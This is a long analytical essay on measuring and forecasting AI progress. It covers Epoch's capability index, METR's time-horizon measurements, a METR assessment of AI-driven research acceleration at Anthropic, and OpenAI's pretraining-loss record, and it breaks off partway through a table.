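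Separate lines for the two kinds of model ranked first on every measure except WeirdML. Epoch tested the ranking by removing observations one at a time, or in blocks for daily data, and checking whether another curve then ranked first. Several of the steepening curves came close on each measure, so Epoch could say that progress had sped up but could not determine a growth rate. The conclusion held for four ways of preparing the data, including one that prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

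The separate lines depend partly on hindsight, because Epoch defined the two groups in 2026, when it was already clear which models had pulled ahead. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers relied more on reinforcement learning and let models use more computation on each answer.

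In a later analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning models. The first line rises 14 points a year and the second rises 6. On 12 September 2024, when o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old pace.

This makes 2024 a poor guide to other years. The frontier gained 16.5 points that year, and the two lines account for 13.5 of them, with 4.5 from ordinary progress before the jump, 4.7 from the jump and 4.3 from faster progress afterwards. The other 3 points arose because the frontier was below its trend line at the end of 2023 and above it at the end of 2024.

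### Could the benchmarks have caused the break?

The benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. Ho and colleagues list release dates for 39 benchmarks, though they report fitting 38. Of the 39, 16 came out in 2022 or earlier, one in 2023, and 22 in April 2024 or later. Many of the new ones test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, the skills that the new training improved most. A critic can therefore argue that the index sped up because its definition of capability shifted towards what reasoning models do well.

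The change could also have distorted the scale. Suppose a new benchmark has a true slope of 0.21, and a model improves by 5 points from a starting score of 50%. Its score will rise to 74%. If the fit gives the benchmark a slope of only 0.105, the same rise will count as a 10-point improvement. Both versions of the method discourage extreme slopes, so they could underestimate the slopes of unusually steep benchmarks. If the new benchmarks were steeper than the old ones on average, steady progress could look like acceleration.

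The old and new benchmarks also overlap less than the method ideally needs. In a table of scores from Epoch AI, GPT-4 got 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. The reasoning model o1 later got 73% on the competition problems. Near 0% or 100%, a wide range of capabilities produces almost the same score, so these two benchmarks provide little information about the gap between the two models.

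Ho and colleagues ran two checks that bear on the problem. They first refitted the index 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks each time. The slope of the frontier stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of the fits, which shows that the overall trend does not depend on a few benchmarks. But a random selection keeps roughly the same balance of old and new benchmarks, so the check cannot rule out that this balance affects the break.

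The second check compared benchmarks that leading developers report with those they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to about two months of progress at the faster pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. If developers had been tuning their models heavily to well-known tests, the gap should have been larger. But this comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so it does not test the change in the mix either.

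Better evidence comes from models that are close in date but differ in training. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scores 133.1 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. DeepSeek-R1, released less than four weeks later, applied reasoning training to the same base model and scores 139.7. Both scores come from the same fit, and the 6.6-point difference equals about a year of progress at the old pace. A stretched scale could exaggerate the size of this difference but could not change which model scores higher.

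This comparison is stronger evidence for a real jump in September 2024 than for the steeper slope that followed. Newer reasoning models could still be gaining points partly because the benchmarks added each year suit them.

The WeirdML result is consistent with both the critic's view and Epoch's. The critic would expect no break on a single benchmark whose content did not change, and Epoch's explanation is that recent training did not focus on working with five attempts and no tools. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales the separate indices for mathematics and software to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether one field sped up more than another. A more direct test would be to search for the break using only benchmarks released before April 2024, although many of those were close to saturation by then.

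If the change in benchmarks created part of the faster trend, that part is a recording change. A forecast of 14 points a year for the index could still be right if new benchmarks keep favouring the same skills, but it would overstate how fast models are improving at other kinds of work. Epoch warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks where a computer cannot easily check the answer.

### A forecast for 2026

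The yearly gains can be used to test an analog-year forecast. Epoch's September 2026 data begin in 2023, so the level at the end of 2022 must come from the older fit that Epoch used to search for the break. That fit alone covers December 2021 to December 2025, so a second forecast can use a single version of the index.

| End of year | September 2026 fit | Gain | Older fit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
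| 2021 | – | – | 109.0 | – |
| 2022 | 118.6 (from older fit) | – | 118.6 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 126.2 | 7.6 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | 142.7 | 16.5 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 155.1 | 12.4 | 154.0 | 11.7 |
| Forecast for 2026 | 162.7 to 171.6 | | 161.2 to 170.5 | |

If the years are exchangeable, the first range has a 50% chance of containing the result and the second has a 60% chance. The older fit is also closer to what a forecaster could have known at the end of 2025.

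In its brief of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, beating the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With seven weeks of the year left, both forecasts were already too low. The gain so far is about 19 points, more than 50% larger than the 12.2 points a forecaster would have predicted by averaging the three gains in the first forecast.

Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models came closer, though it had the advantage of data up to June 2026. Its central value for 12 November is 168.0, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.05, so the new score is at the upper edge. The central line does not reach 174 until about April 2027.

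Traders on the prediction market Manifold expected a higher score than past gains suggested. In *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, they put the chance of a score of 170 or more at about 73%, while still giving a 10% chance to a score below 165.

The failure of the analog-year forecast is only weak evidence against exchangeability. With four past gains, the next one has a 20% chance of being the largest yet even if nothing has changed. Applying the method to earlier years of the older fit gives a range of 133.0 to 135.4 for 2024, which was far too low, and 149.5 to 158.8 for 2025, which contained the actual 154.0. Two of the last three years, 2024 and 2026, set a new high for the yearly gain. If the years are exchangeable, the chance of at least two new highs in those three years is one in six. The case for a break in 2024 therefore rests much more on the individual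 models and on what developers changed in their training than on the yearly gains.

The gains are also uncertain, because the level at the end of 2023 depends on GPT-4's score, for which Epoch gives a 90% range of 120.8 to 130.1. If the score were at the top of that range and the other year-end figures stayed the same, the gains for 2023, 2024 and 2025 would be 11.5, 12.6 and 12.4, which is almost no acceleration. At the bottom of the range, the gain for 2023 would fall to 2.2 and the gain for 2024 would rise to 21.9.

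Later refits also change the published scores. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September their scores were 162.5 and 161.7. In the older table that contains the GSM8K scores, o1 is at 140.8 and GPT-4 at 125.7, which makes the 2024 gain 15.1 points instead of 16.5. These changes are too small to bring 174 inside either range, but they could alter the result for a closer forecast.

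Most of the surprise in 2026 came late in the year. Claude Fable 5 was almost exactly on the trend line when Anthropic released it in June. The frontier rose about 11.5 points over the next five months, roughly twice the pace of the reasoning trend. Five months is too short to tell whether the frontier has jumped again or started rising faster.

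## METR's time horizons: a faster trend and a changed test

METR measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, a unit that is easier to interpret than the ECI's arbitrary points. Its record starts with GPT-2 in 2019. In METR's first analysis, the length of the software tasks that frontier models could complete doubled about every seven months. Later estimates are closer to four months. Over the same period, METR changed its tasks, its software and some of its statistics, so a forecaster needs to know how much of the faster trend comes from the models rather than from these changes.

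### How METR estimates a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

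Each model then attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the same function σ as the ECI:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. For example, with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, a model should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on hard tasks can flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

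A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also has different chances of success on different two-hour tasks, rather than a 50% chance on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across the whole dataset, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds less information than the number of runs suggests, and the precision of a horizon estimate depends mainly on how many different tasks METR has.

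The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against release date. The slope gives the doubling time. The method does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so it does not force their growth to be exponential.

### A faster trend on two versions of the test

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizons of models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months, and noted that growth might have been faster in 2024. Models released later in 2025 supported the faster pace. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a new version of the test and recalculated the trend.

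| Models included | Doubling time, original test | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 1.9 on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 2.2 and 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 3.4 and 4.1 |

The first figure for version 1.1 is a hybrid, because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

On the original test, the horizon doubled 3.4 times a year from 2024 on, compared with 1.9 times a year over the whole record. The new version of the test cannot have caused this acceleration, but it did make the recent trend steeper.

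METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models because the others were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, or had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend.

On the new test, the original GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released the two models 877 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 188 days between them on the old test and every 148 days on the new one. Since the models were the same, this difference is a recording change. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

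METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. This had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 with the new software, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, and the results were nearly the same.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in the fitted curves. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). A 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time, so it hardly affects a trend over several years, but it could matter a good deal to a forecaster comparing two models released a few months apart.

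### Too few long tasks

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, its 50% horizon lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and METR must infer it from a few failures. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about a year of progress even at the faster pace. The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. When METR released version 1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

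*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals were already a problem for older models. Those for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. This much noise may hide a change of pace within one year, even when a trend over several years is still visible.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure, and they modelled a second index, the MCI, as well as the time horizon. The new test includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human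 Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of GPT-6 Astra at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

METR also added open-ended work that a program cannot easily mark, and the models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

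*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the time-horizon trend gives a misleading picture of real work. Naam compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with 80% horizons extrapolated from the same models' ECI scores. The extrapolated horizons, which are not METR measurements, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so shorter horizons on company work are compatible with its results. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied, which is more of a challenge to forecasters. Four months is a short record, but if the slower growth persists, METR's doubling time would be a poor guide to progress on everyday research work.

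### Are equal steps in human time equally hard?

METR's trend treats every doubling of human time as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models by replacing METR's straight line between task difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results better than the straight line did on tasks left out of the fit.

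Frontier models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a period that overlaps with the apparent acceleration. If a small improvement in ability could raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, measuring in human time might account for part of the faster trend. A second result from Nguyen and Fithian makes this unlikely. They estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The acceleration in METR's published figures should therefore appear in the ability estimates too. METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its figures may be better measures of ability than of human time.

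Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried uncertainty in the human task times through the whole calculation. METR treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from few attempts or an expert's guess, and leaves out failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

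The doubling time is more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length would still affect it. If METR's fastest workers tended to take the hardest tasks, the recorded times might be right for 4-minute tasks but only half the typical time for tasks recorded as 256 minutes. The six apparent doublings between those tasks would then be seven, and the true doubling time would be 14% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

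Changing the tasks had a larger effect than any of these variations. Version 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%. A realistic range for the trend should therefore reflect how it varies between sets of tasks, as well as the uncertainty in the human times.

### A new slope, a temporary lift or an S-curve

Past data alone cannot show how long the faster pace will last. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends of different shapes to the version 1.1 data. The trends fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Data from 2026 provide a better test, although the change of tasks in November makes the comparison rough.

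The simplest interpretation is that the slope changed in 2024 and will stay at its new level. This is consistent with Epoch AI's comparison of curves, which favoured separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models on this measure as well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, the old pace of 1.9 doublings a year would give about 19 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time would give about 54. GPT-6 Astra's work week, taken as 40 hours, is closer to the second figure, and the model came out before the year had ended. The evidence for the faster pace is weaker because METR did not measure both models on the same tasks.

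A temporary lift could look the same for a few years. Developers started with little reinforcement learning, so they could increase the compute they used for it much faster than their total training compute. If reinforcement learning started at 4% of training compute and grew tenfold a year while the total grew fourfold, its share would reach 10% after one year, 25% after two and 62.5% after three. It could not grow tenfold again the next year, because it would need more than the total. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total compute, and progress might slow to roughly its earlier pace.

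The 2026 data are evidence against a lift that had ended by the start of the year, but they do not rule out one that ends in 2027. A direct test would require figures on how developers divide their training compute.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a related explanation in late 2026, on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on the ECI sped up about twofold in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, and questions whether AI's help with AI research is needed to explain Anthropic's later speed-up. On this view, each company's faster pace could continue, but the two speed-ups would not combine into a fourfold speed-up at the frontier.

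METR's horizons fit the proposed timing less well. On version 1.1, Anthropic's horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 in May, a doubling time of about four months. Anthropic's models therefore seem to have been improving quickly on software tasks well before late 2025. This evidence is weak because the two models' intervals overlap, at 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 to 170 minutes for Claude Opus 4.

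Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth could soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's original estimates for 15 frontier models and found that its inflection point, where growth in minutes is fastest, was 6 June 2025. This type of curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 for Grok 4 in July, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes.

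Later models went well past the fitted ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the original test, though with a very wide interval. Version 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would bring it to about five hours, which is at the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and far below a work week. The ceiling was so low partly because Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes rather than in logarithms. A five-minute error is 3% of the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in their data, but nearly all of GPT-4's. The fit therefore depended mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. METR objects more generally that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

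Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to establish a rigorous forecast of their own. They also proposed a second model, in which an AI system's horizon is the product of its base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The growth rate of a product of a fixed set of S-curves can only fall over time, so under this model the faster progress after 2024 came from a new component. Exponential growth would continue only if developers kept finding new components.

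This second model is harder to reject. METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the version 1.1 figures of 4.3 months since 2023 and 2.9 months since 2024, so it shows no clear slowdown. But only five months had passed since the second inflection point. After that date, each of the two components could at most double, so the total increase would have to stay below fourfold. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass that limit in about mid-January 2027.

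## Anthropic's internal benchmark record from 2024 to 2026

Public records leave out models that a developer uses internally but has not released. Anthropic's benchmark record includes them, and in the second half of 2026 the company let METR study it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

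### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

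*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and did not try out the unreleased models for this assessment. An unreleased model has no release date, so METR used the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. The type of date can affect the slope. If staff usually get a model two months before the public does, a record that uses release dates for old models and internal dates for new ones would show a speed-up that did not happen.

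Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed. METR reported that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can follow the benchmark estimate in some detail but have to trust METR on much of the rest, especially the causes.

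### How the index yields a speed-up of 1.9

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, uses different data from Epoch's. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of a system card (the document Anthropic publishes about a new model). Few scores link this data to Epoch's public data, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

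In METR's main analysis, the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the slope before it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with the help of an AI model and estimated the recent trend at 29 points a year. The earlier trend would then be about 15 points a year.

The 95% interval for the speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include, and therefore about where to place the break.

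The estimate depends most on METR's assumption about the distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because the distance between two strong models depends on the extra difficulty of the tasks that only the better one can do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer tasks for measuring that distance. If a different assumption shortened every distance in the upper part of the scale by a third, a speed-up of 1.9 would become 1.3 with the same test results.

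*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models may add less information than expected for their number. dprkay notes that two of them have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so each pair probably came from the same pretrained model. One of the two, "Model 3 Early", was a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) tested that version separately and, relying partly on information from Anthropic, judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

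METR's overall figure of about two also draws on the evidence Anthropic removed. METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising.

### Overfitting and a slow baseline

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports two reasons METR gave why its estimate might be too high. The first is overfitting, in which training on material similar to the tests raises a model's scores more than its general ability. Overfitting would create a false speed-up only if it grew faster after October 2025 than before. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because most of the benchmarks are internal.

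The second reason is that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. With a recent slope of 29 points a year, an earlier slope of 15 gives a speed-up of 1.9, but an earlier slope of 20 gives only 1.45. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the second case, the other companies' scores could hide part of a real speed-up at Anthropic.

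Epoch's public index provides a rough check. The frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 it had risen 17.7 points a year, so the later pace was only 8% faster. But the earlier period includes a one-off jump of 4.7 points that came with the first reasoning models. Without that jump, the earlier pace was 13.5 points a year, and the later pace was 1.4 times as fast. This matches METR's figure exactly, but partly by luck, because each slope depends on just two models.

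The baseline also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress crosses this threshold when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A slow baseline would weaken that case, because the policy compares the current pace with the fastest earlier rate rather than the average.

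In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 assessed the new model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

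### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If this is a share of the extra speed, AI supplied about 11 of the 14 extra points a year. On that reading, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without AI's help, or 1.2 times its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR gave other factors a larger role in late 2025. If the pace stayed roughly constant after that, those other factors must have contributed less as AI contributed more. A single straight line through the whole period would not show this shift.

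There is little published evidence for the 80% figure. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, disclosing only that it did not involve AI.

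In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that staff voted with emoji reactions and that METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Faster individual work does not speed up the company's model development by the same factor, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

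### The same change at two companies

Using a breakdown of the public index by company, nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was the same one OpenAI had in 2024, arriving later. OpenAI's speed-up took it past its rivals, and for a while its trend was almost the same as the frontier's. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, and was slightly faster again after both had, so it caught up and took the lead.

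nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help caused the later speed-up because a similar one happened in 2024, when coding agents were not yet good enough to explain it. METR's lower estimate for all developers together fits this account. The industry's baseline already included OpenAI's faster pace, so Anthropic's later change added less to it.

The delay is the weak point of this account. Anthropic already had a reasoning model and fast-growing time horizons in spring 2025, so the account requires Anthropic to have begun large-scale reinforcement learning only months later. METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute any faster.

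METR could test nostalgebraist's explanation because, according to its description of its access, quoted by Mowshowitz, it saw figures for training compute in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. After seeing them, METR still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, which counts against the explanation. The public cannot see the figures, so it is hard to judge how strongly this counts.

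### A jump with Mythos Preview

Another possibility is that much of the change came from a single model. Claude Mythos Preview was the first in a family of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above the trend that ran through Claude Opus 4.6, equal to about five months of progress at the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above the same trend.

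Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump followed by a steeper slope fits quite well. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if it is assumed to start ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview became available, which allows time for the model to affect research.

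dprkay puts the slope after Mythos Preview at 27 to 29 points a year, nearly the same as in METR's trend. The ratio is lower mainly because the earlier line is steeper, at about 17 points a year. Moving the break from October 2025 to Mythos Preview puts the Opus models of the intervening months on the earlier line.

The larger model could have caused a jump even though METR found no faster growth in training compute. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. The Opus models have since gained about 35 points a year, which dprkay attributes partly to learning from Mythos models. The Opus models cannot keep improving at that rate for long without overtaking the Mythos models, so the rate is a poor basis for a forecast.

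### What each explanation implies for 2027

The table takes 15 points a year as the old pace and 29 as the new one.

| Explanation | Course of 2027 | AECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| A jump with Mythos Preview and nothing else | The old pace returns | about 15 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, with its extra gains used up by January | The old pace returns | about 15 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, with gains continuing | The new pace holds | about 29 |
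| A jump and a steeper slope | The new slope holds, without another jump | 27 to 29 |
| AI assistance that grows just enough to sustain the pace | The new pace holds | about 29 |
| AI assistance that doubles the pace again during the year | The pace rises smoothly from 29 to 58 | about 42 |

An analog-year forecast based on the average pace of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would give about 21 points. That forecast would be close only if the speed-up fades partway through 2027.

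AI assistance appears twice in the last rows because a speed-up caused by AI could either continue at a steady rate or feed on itself. Cotra starts from the assumption that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If logarithmic growth is c a year for compute and a for algorithms, doubling the total without changing c requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

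(c + 2a)/a = 2 + c/a.

This is 2.5 if compute contributes half as much as algorithms and 3 if they contribute equally, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for other causes of some of the speed-up. If researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive to speed up output by 2 to 3 times.

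Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For the same reason, AI's help must keep growing to maintain the new pace. If better models increase that help quickly enough, progress keeps accelerating, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up without a shortage of compute for experiments rules out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, but not a bottleneck that appears later. Davidson adds that if AI contributed little, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would also strengthen a later feedback loop.

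A return to the old pace would be easier to notice than further acceleration. By mid-2027, it would leave the record about 7 points below the current trend, while a smooth doubling of the pace would put the record only about 3 points above. Other companies' records could help identify the cause sooner. The late arrival of reasoning training would not easily explain a second speed-up at OpenAI. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which it measures before any such training, has also fallen much faster since early 2026.

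## OpenAI's pretraining loss record from 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The models' pretraining loss, for which lower is better, fell slowly from 2022 through 2025 and then about seven times as fast from early 2026. Public capability indices have no matching break in early 2026.

### How log-perplexity works

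A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token.

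Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain on average as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as training a compressor, because predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. A model with a 10% lower loss than another model that uses the same tokens can compress the same text into a file 10% smaller.

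Loss avoids some of the problems of an index like the ECI. Epoch has to keep adding harder benchmarks to the ECI and estimate how they relate to the old ones. A developer can measure the loss of old and new models on the same fixed dataset, as long as it keeps that dataset out of training. Loss also does not bunch up near 100% as models improve, the way benchmark scores can.

### Thirteen models and two slopes

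OpenAI's record covers the base models behind 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from the company's own codebase. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), an article in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), gives four of the loss values. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
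|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37% |
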